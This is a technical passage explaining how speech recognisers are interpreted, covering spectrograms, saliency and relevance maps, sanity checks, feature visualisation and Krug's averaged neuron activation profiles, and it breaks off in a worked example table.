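# Interpreting speech recognition models by comparing their internal activations

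## Speech recognisers, spectrograms and activations

A speech recogniser is a neural network that turns recorded speech into letters, words or phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language). Research on how trained networks arrive at their outputs developed largely on networks that classify photographs, and many of its methods produce a picture, typically a heatmap laid over the photograph to mark the pixels that matter most to the output. Anyone can see that something is wrong if the output is "dog" but the marked pixels all lie on the grass.

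For speech, the same methods mark regions of a spectrogram, a grid of sound energy with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Most people cannot read a spectrogram, so they cannot tell whether it is sensible for a recogniser to depend on a bright patch at 1,900 Hz. Krug's doctoral thesis, *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), proposed a check that does not require reading spectrograms. Most listeners would agree that a spoken "a" sounds more like "e" than like "t". A network's neurons respond to each sound with numbers, called activations. The check is to record the activations for many instances of each sound and test whether those for "a" are also more similar to those for "e" than to those for "t".

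A person checking the network only needs an opinion about which sounds are similar. Krug treats agreement with that opinion as a sign that the network has learned reasonable concepts, and disagreement as a reason to doubt that it uses acoustic concepts at all.

### From a recording to a spectrogram

A microphone picks up vibrations in the air, and a computer stores their amplitude many times a second. All the recordings discussed here were sampled at 16 kHz, so one second of sound is a list of 16,000 numbers, called the waveform. Some recognisers take the waveform directly as input, but Krug's networks take a log-mel spectrogram, which is calculated from the waveform in a few steps.

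The first step is to cut the waveform into short overlapping windows. Krug's windows are 512 samples (32 ms) long and start 128 samples (8 ms) apart, so neighbouring windows share three quarters of their sound. A Fourier transform then measures how much of each frequency a window contains, and squaring the result gives the power at that frequency.

Most of the information in speech is in the lower frequencies, so an evenly spaced frequency axis would waste much of its resolution on the higher ones. The mel scale avoids this by using narrow bands at low frequencies and wide bands at high frequencies. Krug divides the range up to 8 kHz into 128 mel bands, about half of them below 2 kHz. The last step is to take the logarithm of the power in each band, because otherwise a few large values would obscure the many small ones.

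The result is 125 columns a second with 128 values in each, which is again 16,000 numbers a second. The conversion loses information because it discards the part of the Fourier transform that records how the waves line up in time, and because the squaring and the sorting into bands cannot be undone exactly. A marked patch of a spectrogram therefore does not convert cleanly back into a sound to play and judge by ear.

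### Speech sounds and their labels

Comparing responses to "a", "e" and "t" requires knowing where each sound occurs in a recording. Phonemes are better labels for this than letters because each phoneme occupies a definite stretch of time. The letters "ough", for example, stand for different sounds in "though", "tough" and "through", and in "though" they make a single sound, so no part of the recording corresponds to the "g" alone.

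TIMIT, a small corpus of English speech, has hand-made labels for those stretches. It holds about five hours of audio in 6,300 recordings, ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. In the recording of the words "X-ray films", every time step has a symbol such as /eh/, /s/ or /ey/. Two of the ten sentences were the same for every speaker, and Krug left most of those recordings out of training to keep the networks from overfitting to them. That left 3,696 recordings for training and 1,358 for testing.

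LibriSpeech is far larger than TIMIT, with about 1,000 hours of audiobook readings, but it includes only the text of what each reader said. In earlier work on LibriSpeech, Krug used a separate model to translate the words into phonemes. These phoneme labels gave no way to compare a predicted letter with the phonemes spoken at that point in the recording. The later experiments use TIMIT, despite its smaller size, because it allows that comparison.

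Vowels and plosives look different on a spectrogram. In a vowel, air flows freely and the shape of the vocal tract strengthens certain frequency bands, called formants. Krug, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*, averaged many spectrograms of the same phoneme and compared each average with the rest of the data. The vowels /aa/ (as in "father") and /ae/ (as in "cat") both showed a formant at around 700 Hz, but the second formant was at around 1,200 Hz for /aa/ and 1,900 Hz for /ae/. The bands in these averages are wider than any one person's formants because voices differ.

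A speaker makes a plosive, such as /t/, /p/ or /k/, by blocking the air and then releasing it. The average for /t/ changed suddenly from high to low intensity across all frequencies at once. TIMIT gives the blocked phase, or closure, its own symbol, so /tcl/ usually comes just before /t/. The later comparisons also involve fricatives, such as /s/ and /z/, in which air hisses through a narrow gap, and nasals, such as /n/, in which air escapes through the nose.

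### Convolution, activations and gradients

Krug adapted the test networks from Wav2Letter, a recogniser that Collobert, Puhrsch and Synnaeve (2016), in *Wav2Letter*, built almost entirely out of convolutions over time. A convolution slides a small pattern of weights, called a filter, along the input and computes one number at each stop. For filter $i$ at output step $t$, that number is

$$y_t^i = b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{d_x}\sum_{k=1}^{k_w} w_{i,j,k}\; x^{j}_{\,d_w (t-1)+k}$$

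Here $x$ is the input, with $d_x$ values at every time step. The filter covers $k_w$ steps at once and moves forward $d_w$ steps at a time (the stride). Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b_i$. In the first layer of Krug's networks, $d_x$ is 128 (the mel bands), $k_w$ is 48 and $d_w$ is 2. Each filter therefore has 6,144 weights and spans all frequencies and 48 columns of the spectrogram, or roughly 0.4 seconds of speech.

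Every hidden layer then sets negative results to zero. The resulting numbers are the activations, and the activations of one filter at every time step form its feature map. Because of the stride of 2, a feature map has half as many time steps as the spectrogram. The next layer treats the previous layer's feature maps much as the first layer treats the mel bands. However, a plot of a hidden layer is even harder to read than a spectrogram, because the order of feature maps within a layer is arbitrary, whereas mel bands run from low to high.

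The gradient of the training error with respect to a weight is the rate at which the error changes when that weight changes slightly. Training uses these gradients to move each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Gradients can also be calculated in a trained network. The gradient of an output with respect to an input value or an activation is that value's saliency, which measures how strongly the output would change if the value changed slightly.

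### Training without time labels

A transcript gives the order of the letters but not their timing. Krug's networks score every symbol at every output step, so training has to match a short text to a much longer series of outputs. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) does this by counting every possible timing of the right text as correct.

CTC adds a blank symbol to the alphabet. To read off a transcription, one merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With five output steps, "c, c, a, blank, t" and "blank, c, a, t, t" both reduce to "cat", and so do 26 other sequences. The training error is

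$$L = -\log \sum_{\pi} \exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\pi_t)\Big)$$

where $\pi$ runs over all sequences of length $T$ that reduce to the right text, and $f_t(\pi_t)$ is the log-probability that the network assigns to the sequence's symbol at step $t$. Minimising $L$ raises the total probability of the right text, however the network spreads it over time. The blank has two uses: it fills the steps between letters, and it keeps the two l's of "caterpillar" from merging into one. Collobert and colleagues had trained the original Wav2Letter with a criterion of their own that needs no blank, and reported letter error rates close to those of CTC (10.1% against 10.5% on clean LibriSpeech test recordings). Krug used CTC.

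The CTC error does not require a network to output "t" when the speaker says it, which makes the network harder to interpret. Krug found that an early model's predictions were offset from the sound by inconsistent amounts, so the time of an output is a poor guide to where the sound is in the recording.

### The five test networks

The reference network, W2L, outputs letters and has 12 layers, one more than Wav2Letter. Krug added the extra layer so that plots of all the layers would fill a rectangular grid. W2P has the same design as W2L but outputs phonemes. W2P_shallow also outputs phonemes but has only six layers, because phonemes were expected to be easier to predict than letters.

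For the remaining two networks, the experimenter has some idea of the answer beforehand. Krug took the first five layers of the trained W2P_shallow, added seven new layers on top to recreate the W2L design, and trained only the new layers to output letters. In this network, W2L_TL_frozen, information about phonemes should be clearest at layer 5, the deepest layer that comes from the phoneme recogniser. Krug then obtained W2L_TL_finetuned by further training all the layers except those that normalise the activations.

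How much sound can influence one output follows from the layer sizes that Krug and colleagues list for W2L. This stretch of input is the receptive field. The first layer's filters cover 48 spectrogram steps. After the stride of 2, neighbouring activations lie two spectrogram steps apart, so each of the eight following layers, with filters 7 wide, extends the field by 6 × 2 = 12 steps. Layer 10 has filters 32 wide and adds 31 × 2 = 62. The last two layers have filters of width 1 and add nothing:

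$$48 + 8\times 6\times 2 + 31\times 2 = 206 \text{ steps}$$

At 8 ms a step, this is about 1.65 seconds, which Krug rounds to 2 seconds. W2P_shallow has only four of the 7-wide layers and no layer 10, so its receptive field is 48 + 4 × 6 × 2 = 96 steps, or about 0.77 seconds. To compare activations, Krug cut the TIMIT spectrograms into about 330,000 overlapping excerpts of 206 steps. For each excerpt, each of W2L's first nine layers produces 256 feature maps of 103 steps, or more than 26,000 activations.

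| Network | Layers | Output | Starting weights | Receptive field | Edits per training sentence | Edits per test sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2L | 12 | letters | none | 206 steps | 0.23 | 8.87 |
| W2P | 12 | phonemes | none | 206 steps | 0.15 | 15.80 |
| W2P_shallow | 6 | phonemes | none | 96 steps | 0.59 | 15.13 |
| W2L_TL_frozen | 12 | letters | W2P_shallow | 206 steps | 0.43 | 8.07 |
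| W2L_TL_finetuned | 12 | letters | W2L_TL_frozen | 206 steps | 0.06 | 7.83 |

The edits in the table are the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the network's output into the right transcription. Letter counts cannot be compared with phoneme counts. All five networks are nearly perfect on the sentences they trained on and much worse on new ones. This is unsurprising, since 300,000 training batches of 16 recordings amount to about 1,300 passes over the same 3,696 sentences. Krug acknowledges the poor generalisation but does not consider it a problem, because the aim was to try out a method of analysis. That seems fair for the method, but a pattern in W2L's activations may arise because the network has partly memorised its training data, and a good recogniser would not necessarily show it.

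### Transformer recognisers

Two later recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, use the transformer design. Its central operation, self-attention, computes each position's new activations as a weighted mixture of information from the whole sequence, with weights that depend on the sequence's contents. A single activation can therefore depend on sound from anywhere in the recording, so the calculation that gave 206 steps for W2L does not apply to these models.

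In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) fed the raw waveform into seven convolutional layers, which produce one set of values about every 20 ms from 25 ms of sound, and then into a transformer of 12 or 24 blocks. The first phase of training uses no transcripts. About half of the time steps are hidden, and the network learns to tell the right content for each hidden step from 100 wrong candidates taken from the same recording. The researchers then added an output layer and trained the network with CTC on transcribed speech, using letters for LibriSpeech and phonemes for TIMIT. After a first phase on 53,200 hours of untranscribed audio, a network trained on only ten minutes of transcribed speech and combined with a separate language model reached a word error rate of 4.8% on clean LibriSpeech recordings.

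Like W2L, Whisper starts from a log-mel spectrogram, with 80 bands and a step of 10 ms. Radford, Kim and colleagues built Whisper from two transformers (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). An encoder processes 30 seconds of sound at a time, and a decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, using the encoder's activations and the text so far. The decoder therefore also acts as a language model, and its activations reflect likely wording as well as sound. W2L has no such component. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, with whatever transcripts accompanied it. This supervision is "weak" because nobody could guarantee that the transcripts were accurate (*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, a 2025 survey).

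W2L and Whisper differ greatly in scale. W2L has about 26 million weights, going by its layer sizes, and was trained on part of TIMIT's five hours of speech. The Whisper models that Radford and colleagues describe have between 39 million and 1.55 billion parameters, and were trained for only two or three passes through their data. Krug's convolutional networks are test objects for a method, small enough to retrain at will and to build with phonemes at a chosen depth. We can learn little from their error rates about the systems that people use to transcribe speech.

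## What happens when image explanations are applied to spectrograms

An input-space explanation describes a network's behaviour using something in the same form as the network's input. For a network that classifies photographs, the explanation is a picture. It may be a saliency map, which marks the parts of an existing photograph that influenced the output. Or it may be a new picture generated to excite chosen neurons as strongly as possible, a technique called feature visualisation. Both methods mainly require gradients, which can also be computed for a speech recogniser, so they can be applied to spectrograms with few changes, but the results are much harder to use.

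### Three ways to calculate a saliency map

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$ at every pixel, where $S$ is the network's score for a label such as "dog" and $x$ is the pixel's value. A pixel with a large gradient may have contributed little to the score. If a network computed $S = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ and $x_1$ were zero, $x_1$ would have the larger gradient but would have contributed nothing.

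Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is meant to measure the contribution. It starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them sent:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight that connects it to $j$. If two inputs sent 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note that in some simple networks a common variant of LRP amounts to multiplying each input value by its gradient. Bright pixels and loud frequencies then get larger relevance scores than dimmer or quieter ones with the same gradient.

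Grad-CAM works from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the score over each feature map $A^k$ to get one weight $\alpha_k$ per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

$$\text{map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM's heatmap is as coarse as the feature maps, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph. The feature maps of Krug's W2L network have no frequency axis, so Grad-CAM could mark moments in a recording but not frequencies.

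### How a spectrogram differs from a photograph

Both axes of a photograph are distances. If a dog moves up or to the left in the picture, it is still a dog. A sound that moves along the time axis of a spectrogram also remains the same sound, but if it moves up the frequency axis it may become a different vowel or a different person's voice.

A dog fills one connected patch of a photograph, but the formants of a vowel lie in separate frequency bands, and a listener usually needs more than one of them to identify the vowel. A saliency map gives each value its own score, so when two bands are bright, the map doesn't show whether the network needs both or could identify the vowel from either one alone.

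In a photo of a dog in front of a fence, each pixel belongs to either the dog or the fence. Sounds add together instead. If a car passes while someone is talking, the microphone picks up both, and a single spectrogram value can contain energy from each. An explanation that highlights that value does not show which sound the network used.

In *Explaining Spectrograms in Machine Learning*, James, Balamurali and colleagues (2024) ran into several of these difficulties with ResNet-101, an image network already trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They trained it further to tell five English vowels apart, using 79,269 vowel recordings cut from one woman's speech. To explain its outputs, they used class activation mapping, a predecessor of Grad-CAM that takes its weights from the output layer instead of from gradients.

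The network classified more than 96% of the vowels correctly. For the vowels in "see" and "too", the maps were brightest above 5,500 Hz, well above the formants that phoneticians use. James and colleagues suggest that these vowels have energy at those frequencies, and also that the high frequencies may reflect noise in the recordings, but the maps are consistent with both explanations. For the vowel in "cat", the map also had a band between 500 and 1,000 Hz, which matches the first formant.

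The researchers then removed everything above 4,000 Hz and trained a second network on what remained. Its pattern of errors was much the same as the first network's, yet for the vowel in "father" the bright and dark regions of the map had swapped places. The two networks may have learned different cues, but the maps alone are not enough to tell. James and colleagues found that the maps also did not explain some of the confusions between vowels.

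A third network learned to distinguish voiced sounds, in which the vocal folds vibrate, from unvoiced ones such as /s/, with more than 98% accuracy. For the unvoiced sounds, the maps were brightest below 700 Hz, where such sounds have little energy. James and colleagues had not expected this, but it makes sense if the network identified unvoiced sounds by the absence of vibration. A map that highlights an area because something is missing there is easy to misread, and interpreting it correctly requires some knowledge of phonetics.

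These maps also have limited resolution. The last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-101 divides a picture of the size James and colleagues used into a 7 × 7 grid. With frequencies up to 11,025 Hz on an evenly spaced axis, each cell covers about 1,575 Hz. A reported band of 500 Hz is narrower than one cell, so its edges come largely from stretching the grid to fit the picture.

### AudioMNIST: testing a map by changing the sound

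Looking at a map settles little, so it is better to treat the map as a hypothesis and test it. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) did this in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, using AudioMNIST, a dataset they recorded for the purpose. It contains 30,000 recordings of the digits zero to nine in English, about 9.5 hours in total. Each of 60 speakers, 12 women and 48 men, said every digit 50 times.

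The researchers trained two kinds of network to name the digit and, as a separate task, to tell whether the speaker was male or female. AlexNet, an image classifier, received spectrograms of 227 × 227 values, while AudioNet received the waveform as a list of 8,000 numbers. For the second task they used only 24 speakers, half of them women, so that guessing would be right half the time. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test recordings.

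| Network | Input | Digit | Speaker's sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | spectrogram | 95.82% | 95.87% |
| AudioNet | waveform | 92.53% | 91.74% |

AudioNet's accuracy on the second task varied widely between test groups, mainly because it kept misclassifying one speaker.

Becker and colleagues used LRP to explain the outputs. For the same recording of a woman saying "zero", the relevance fell on different parts of the spectrogram depending on the task. When AlexNet classified the speaker's sex, most of the relevance lay at low frequencies, which suggested that the network used the fundamental frequency (the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, heard as pitch) and its lowest multiples. To test this, the researchers stretched or squeezed the frequency axis of the test spectrograms so that men's voices had roughly the pitch of women's and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, far below chance,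 so the network assigned about four in five altered recordings to the opposite sex.

This is strong evidence that the network relied on where the energy lay along the frequency axis, but weaker evidence that it used the fundamental frequency in particular. Stretching the whole axis also moves the formants, which tend to differ between men and women too.

On the digit task, the maps differed from digit to digit, but Becker and colleagues could not easily connect them to phonemes or particular frequency ranges. They had been able to form the pitch hypothesis because there is one well-known cue for the speaker's sex, and it lies in one part of the spectrogram. A spoken digit is a sequence of several phonemes, each with its own pattern, and they had no similarly simple hypothesis to test. A speech recogniser's task is much closer to naming digits than to judging pitch.

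For the waveform network, a map gives a score to each of 8,000 samples and shows little except that larger samples matter more. The researchers tested it by setting samples to zero. Zeroing a random 1% of the signal left digit accuracy at about 92%, zeroing the 1% with the largest amplitude reduced it to 85%, and zeroing the 1% with the highest relevance reduced it to 77%. The LRP scores therefore reflect more than amplitude, though amplitude accounts for about half of the drop. Becker and colleagues suspect that the network relies mainly on the outline of the waveform, which survives random deletions but not the loss of its peaks. On the other task, they could zero up to 60% of the samples at random before accuracy began to fall.

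### Three methods, three different maps

Digit classifiers output one label per recording, whereas Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a complete speech recogniser, outputs a letter or a space for every short frame of sound. At each step the network receives 19 frames with 26 numbers each, so explaining one letter means scoring 494 input values. *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (Markert, Parracone and colleagues, 2022) compared the size of the gradient, LRP and SHAP as ways to explain DeepSpeech's output. SHAP replaces random combinations of input values with typical values from other recordings and estimates how much each value contributes on average to the change in the output.

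Markert and colleagues applied the gradient, LRP and SHAP to 360 recordings and illustrated the results with the sentence "it has been mentioned but the article is not mine". The gradient was largest for the lowest and some of the highest of the 26 numbers. LRP put most of the relevance on the lowest ten. SHAP spread it evenly over all 26, but its values differed clearly between frames with letters and frames with spaces. Markert and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the methods themselves, because LRP takes the size of the activations into account, the gradient does not, and SHAP's results depend on which typical values one substitutes.

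The maps are even harder to interpret because the 26 numbers are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), not frequencies. MFCCs summarise the shape of the whole spectrum, with the low coefficients describing its broad slope and the high ones its finer ripples. A mark on the twentieth coefficient therefore does not correspond to any one place on a spectrogram, or to anything a person could identify in the sound.

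Markert and colleagues lean towards LRP because it is fast and gives detailed results, but they say no method is clearly the best. The underlying problem, in their view, is that nobody knows which parts of the input should matter, so there is nothing to check the maps against.

Both the gradient and LRP did show that the first eight of the 19 frames had less influence than frames nine to fourteen. The researchers attribute this to DeepSpeech carrying a memory of earlier sound from step to step, which means the coming frames provide more new information. This finding concerns only time, so readers can understand it without knowing how to read an MFCC.

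### Saliency maps from networks with random weights

People can be wrong even about maps that look right to them. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took an image classifier, Inception v3, and replaced its trained weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer back to the input. By the end, nothing the network had learned remained. A map that explains what the network learned should change as the weights are replaced.

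The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the layers, produced maps that hardly changed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. When the researchers multiplied the gradient by the input, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many of the layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had lost nearly all its resemblance to the original. The outline remained because the bird is in the input, and multiplying the input by almost anything leaves some trace of it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that the shape of a bird also survived the randomisation of several blocks when LRP was applied to another image network.

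In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks to memorise the wrong labels. Several methods still produced maps that traced the digit or object in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp transitions in a picture without using a network.

Spectrograms have sharp transitions too, along the edges of formants and at the sudden release of a plosive, so an edge detector would mark exactly the features a phonetician would hope to see. A map that follows the formants is therefore poor evidence by itself that the recogniser uses them. Becker and colleagues' deletion test is better evidence for LRP than the appearance of its maps, because the drop in accuracy depends on the trained network.

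*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. In a picture with one object, a trained network and a random one may well both respond to that object's outline. The study used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and on these both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test. It does not dispute that an explanation has to depend on the network. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) adapted the test to time series by randomising a network layer by layer and averaging how similar the resulting maps were to the original.

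### Generating an input for chosen neurons

Feature visualisation avoids one weakness of saliency maps, their dependence on a particular recording. It starts from noise, calculates how changing each input value would affect the chosen neuron's activation, and adjusts the input to increase that activation. After enough repetitions, the input is close to the one that activates the neuron most strongly, at least among inputs similar to the starting noise.

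Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, used this procedure on an 11-layer relative of W2L that they had trained on LibriSpeech. The title's profiles, or GradNAPs, are average responses to a group of inputs, in which activations count for less if the output is insensitive to them. For each phoneme, the researchers picked the five neurons in a layer with the strongest average response, whether above or below the neuron's usual level. A neuron here is one filter. They chose five at once because networks tend to spread the information about a class over several neurons. They then searched for a single spectrogram that minimised

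$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{n:\,r_n>0} a_n + \sum_{n:\,r_n<0} a_n$$

where $r_n$ is the strength of neuron $n$'s response to the phoneme, with a minus sign if the neuron is less active than usual, and $a_n$ is the neuron's value at one time step before the network sets negative results to zero. Minimising the loss pushes the first kind of neuron up and the second kind down. Using the value before the cut-off matters, since a neuron that outputs zero has a gradient of zero and would give the search nothing to follow.

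Krug and Stober added two penalties on large input values to discourage the search from filling the spectrogram with meaningless energy. They divided both penalties by the size of the layer's receptive field, because deeper layers respond to longer stretches of input and the same penalty would otherwise weigh more heavily on them. The search started from very faint noise and took 16 steps.

The method worked in the second layer. The input for the five neurons most responsive to /AE/, the vowel in "cat", had high energy near 700 and 1,900 Hz, as does the average spectrogram of that vowel. The input for /T/ had several abrupt drops in intensity across most frequencies. This repetition is odd because a speaker releases the air only once when saying /t/. Krug and Stober attribute it to the neurons detecting the same pattern in different contexts and to the search not restricting the pattern to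 one moment.

In deeper layers, the repetition dominated the generated inputs. They still differed between phonemes, but Krug and Stober describe them as "not natural" and chose not to print them. Stronger penalties might have produced more speech-like pictures, but they warn that such pictures could mislead, because the penalties would create part of what one sees. The technique therefore gave readable results for a layer close to the spectrogram, where the neurons still respond to simple acoustic patterns, but failed in the deeper layers, where one would look for more abstract features.

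### Explanations to listen to

Most people who cannot read a spectrogram can judge speech by ear, so an obvious remedy is to turn the explanation into sound. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019) describes one attempt, using a network trained to recognise 35 spoken words with 82.75% accuracy. The researchers generated spectrograms that the network would assign to a chosen word, then converted them to audio with WaveNet, a neural speech synthesiser. They needed a synthesiser because a generated spectrogram has no original recording to supply the timing of the waves.

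Starting from noise, the search reached the chosen word 96.8% of the time. A second network with the same design and training agreed with the first on only 7.6% of the words, so most of the generated inputs exploited peculiarities of the first network. Restricting the search to spectrograms that a decoder trained on real speech could produce lowered the success rate slightly, to 92.1%, but raised agreement with the second network to 67.5%.

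Paid listeners rated how clear the results were on a scale from 1 (no recognisable speech) to 5. Only one of the 35 words averaged above 1.5 without the decoder, compared with 23 with it. Real recordings that had passed through the synthesiser scored about 4 at best. Even the improved sounds were mostly poor, although the listeners knew which word they were supposed to hear, which made the test easier than having to identify the word. The decoder also raises the problem that Krug and Stober had with stronger penalties, which is that the result may sound like speech because the decoder can produce little else.

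One can search a collection of real speech recordings for the excerpts that activate a neuron most and play them one after another. The excerpts will sound natural, but the listener has to guess what they have in common. If most of them contain an "o" and most of the speakers are men, the neuron may be responding to the vowel, the low pitch or both.

Saliency maps can also be turned into sound, and here a recording does exist. L-MAC (Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers) learns to select the regions of a spectrogram that support the classifier's output, and plays only those regions. *AnomSep* (2026) points out that the result is an estimate, and that the classifier need not give the same output when given that sound. A listener may therefore hear a convincing dog bark that the classifier would not recognize as one. *AnomSep*'s own method, which detects abnormal sounds, calculates its score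 directly from the sound it plays. This avoids the problem, but the detector has to be built that way from the start.

*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026) examines whether such explanations can be trusted. It compares four listenable methods on the task of detecting disease from recordings of poultry, and measures both their reliability and their fidelity to the classifier. The methods include a version of L-MAC that generates the waveform directly, and two that alter parts of the sound and fit a simple model to the changes in the classifier's output.

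Explanations can also use whole words instead of patches of a spectrogram. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) silenced one word at a time and measured how far the output probability fell. In a wav2vec 2.0 model that classifies spoken commands, silencing "bedroom" in "Turn up the bedroom heat" lowered the probability of the right location by 0.997, and silencing "up" lowered the probability of the right action by 0.545. These results are easy to understand, and the method suits systems that extract the intention from a whole sentence. But a recogniser's main job is to identify the words, so its failure to transcribe a silenced word is unsurprising.

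*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) silences everything in a recording except the moments that mattered most to a classifier, then passes the remaining sound to six models that describe audio in words. A language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five recurring concepts. This method can cover far more recordings than a person could listen to, but it relies on additional networks whose descriptions may be wrong, so the researchers compare the six models with one another.

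These methods make the marked part of an input easier to judge, but they still only mark part of the input. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) observes that most explanation methods for audio still identify important regions or features of the sound and do not directly explain what the hidden neurons encode. Finding out which sounds a network treats as similar requires comparing its activations.

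## The average response of a layer to a group of inputs

A layer's activations depend on the speaker and the surrounding words as well as the sound itself, so one recording of each sound is not enough to compare a recogniser's responses to "a", "e" and "t". Krug therefore averages the layer's activations over many examples of each sound and calls each average a neuron activation profile (NAP), or profile for short.

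### Groups and profiles

Let $X$ be the set of all inputs, which for Krug's recognisers are short excerpts from TIMIT spectrograms. A group $G$ is any subset of $X$, such as all the excerpts in which someone says /t/. If $A_l(x)$ stands for all the activations of layer $l$ for the input $x$, the profile of $G$ in that layer is

$$N_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G} A_l(x)$$

where $|G|$ is the number of inputs in the group. Krug averages each position separately, so a profile has as many values as the layer has activations for one excerpt. In W2L, for example, the value for the fifth feature map at step 40 is the average of what that filter output at step 40 for every excerpt in the group. This only makes sense if the sound falls at about the same step each time, so Krug first shifts the excerpts to line them up.

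A profile covers one layer because layers differ in size and in their range of values. Krug recommends recording the activations after the layer has set negative results to zero, and skipping layers that only rescale the previous layer's output. The spectrogram counts as a layer, and its profile is an average spectrogram. A hidden layer's profile is as hard to interpret as the activations it averages, and is useful only when compared with other profiles.

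### The model from brain research

Krug took the idea from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp. Suppose researchers want to know how the brain responds to a click. A single measurement is noisy, because the skull interferes with the signal and the brain is doing many other things at the same time. The researchers therefore play the click many times, line up the measurements at the moment of the click and average them. Activity unrelated to the click differs each time and tends to cancel out, leaving the brain's typical response to the click, which is called the event-related potential.

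Krug and Stober average a trained network's activations over different recordings of the same phoneme, so that differences between speakers and pronunciations cancel out. Averaging over repeats of one recording would change nothing, because the network computes the same activations each time.

Averaging EEG measurements removes unwanted noise, but averaging a layer's responses can hide differences between speakers, which are part of what the network computes. A layer might encode the speaker's sex as clearly as the phoneme, and a comparison of phoneme profiles would not reveal this if every phoneme group had the same mix of men and women. Krug describes the connection between networks and brains as mainly narrative, and points out that other fields also average aligned data, for example to remove noise from images.

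### Subtracting a baseline

Some neurons are highly active whatever the sound, which makes all the profiles look alike and can hide less active neurons that distinguish one sound from another. Krug corrects for this by subtracting a baseline from every profile. A neuron's value is then positive if it is more active than usual for the group and negative if it is less active.

There are two ways to calculate the baseline. One is to average over all the examples, and the other is to average over the profiles of the $m$ groups:

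$$\bar A = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} A_l(x) \qquad\qquad \bar N = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} N_{G_j}$$

Krug and Stober used $\bar A$, as did *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*. Krug's thesis uses $\bar N$ by default, partly because it takes less computation and partly because it copes better with groups of very different sizes. If every input belongs to exactly one group, $\bar A$ is also an average of the group profiles, but one in which each profile counts in proportion to the size of its group:

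$$\bar A = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|G_j|}{|X|}\, N_{G_j}$$

Krug's largest phoneme group in TIMIT is /s/, with 23,556 examples. The smallest, with 99, is /eng/, a rare "ng" that forms its own syllable. In $\bar A$, /s/ therefore counts 238 times as much as /eng/, but in $\bar N$ the two count equally.

Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 2 over the 990 inputs of one group and 4 over the 10 inputs of another. The average over all inputs is 2.02, and subtracting it leaves −0.02 for the large group and 1.98 for the small one. The neuron seems to have no particular response to the large group because that group supplied nearly all of the inputs in the baseline. Averaging the two group averages instead gives a baseline of 3, and subtracting that leaves −1 for the large group and 1 for the small one.

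$\bar N$ gives small groups the same weight as large ones, even though their averages are less reliable. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it is about 15 times larger for /eng/ than for /s/ if both sounds vary equally. But TIMIT has 61 phoneme classes, so only 1/61 of the error in the /eng/ average reaches the baseline, and this drawback seems minor.

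Krug also tested how many examples a profile needs, using random subsets of phoneme groups in the six-layer phoneme recogniser W2P_shallow. The similarity between a subset's profile and the full profile depended mainly on the number of examples in the subset, and much less on the size of the whole group. Using a fixed number of examples per phoneme would therefore save computation and remove most of the imbalance.

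### A worked example

Krug illustrates the effect of subtracting the average profile with three imaginary groups and two neurons. The profiles are [1.0, 1.2] for group A, [2.0, 1.0] for B and [1.4, 2.0] for C. Their average is [1.47, 1.40], and subtracting it gives [−0.47, −0.20] for A, [0.53, −0.40] for B and [−0.07, 0.60] for C.

The Euclidean distance between two profiles is the length of the straight line between them. The cosine distance depends only on their directions from the origin:

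$$d_{\cos}(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

The cosine distance is 0 for profiles that point the same way, 1 for profiles at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The last column of the table gives the Pearson correlation distance, which Krug equates with the cosine distance after subtraction.

| Pair | Euclidean, before and after | Cosine, before | Cosine, after | Pearson, before and after |
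|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.020 | 0.084 | 1.499 | 2 |
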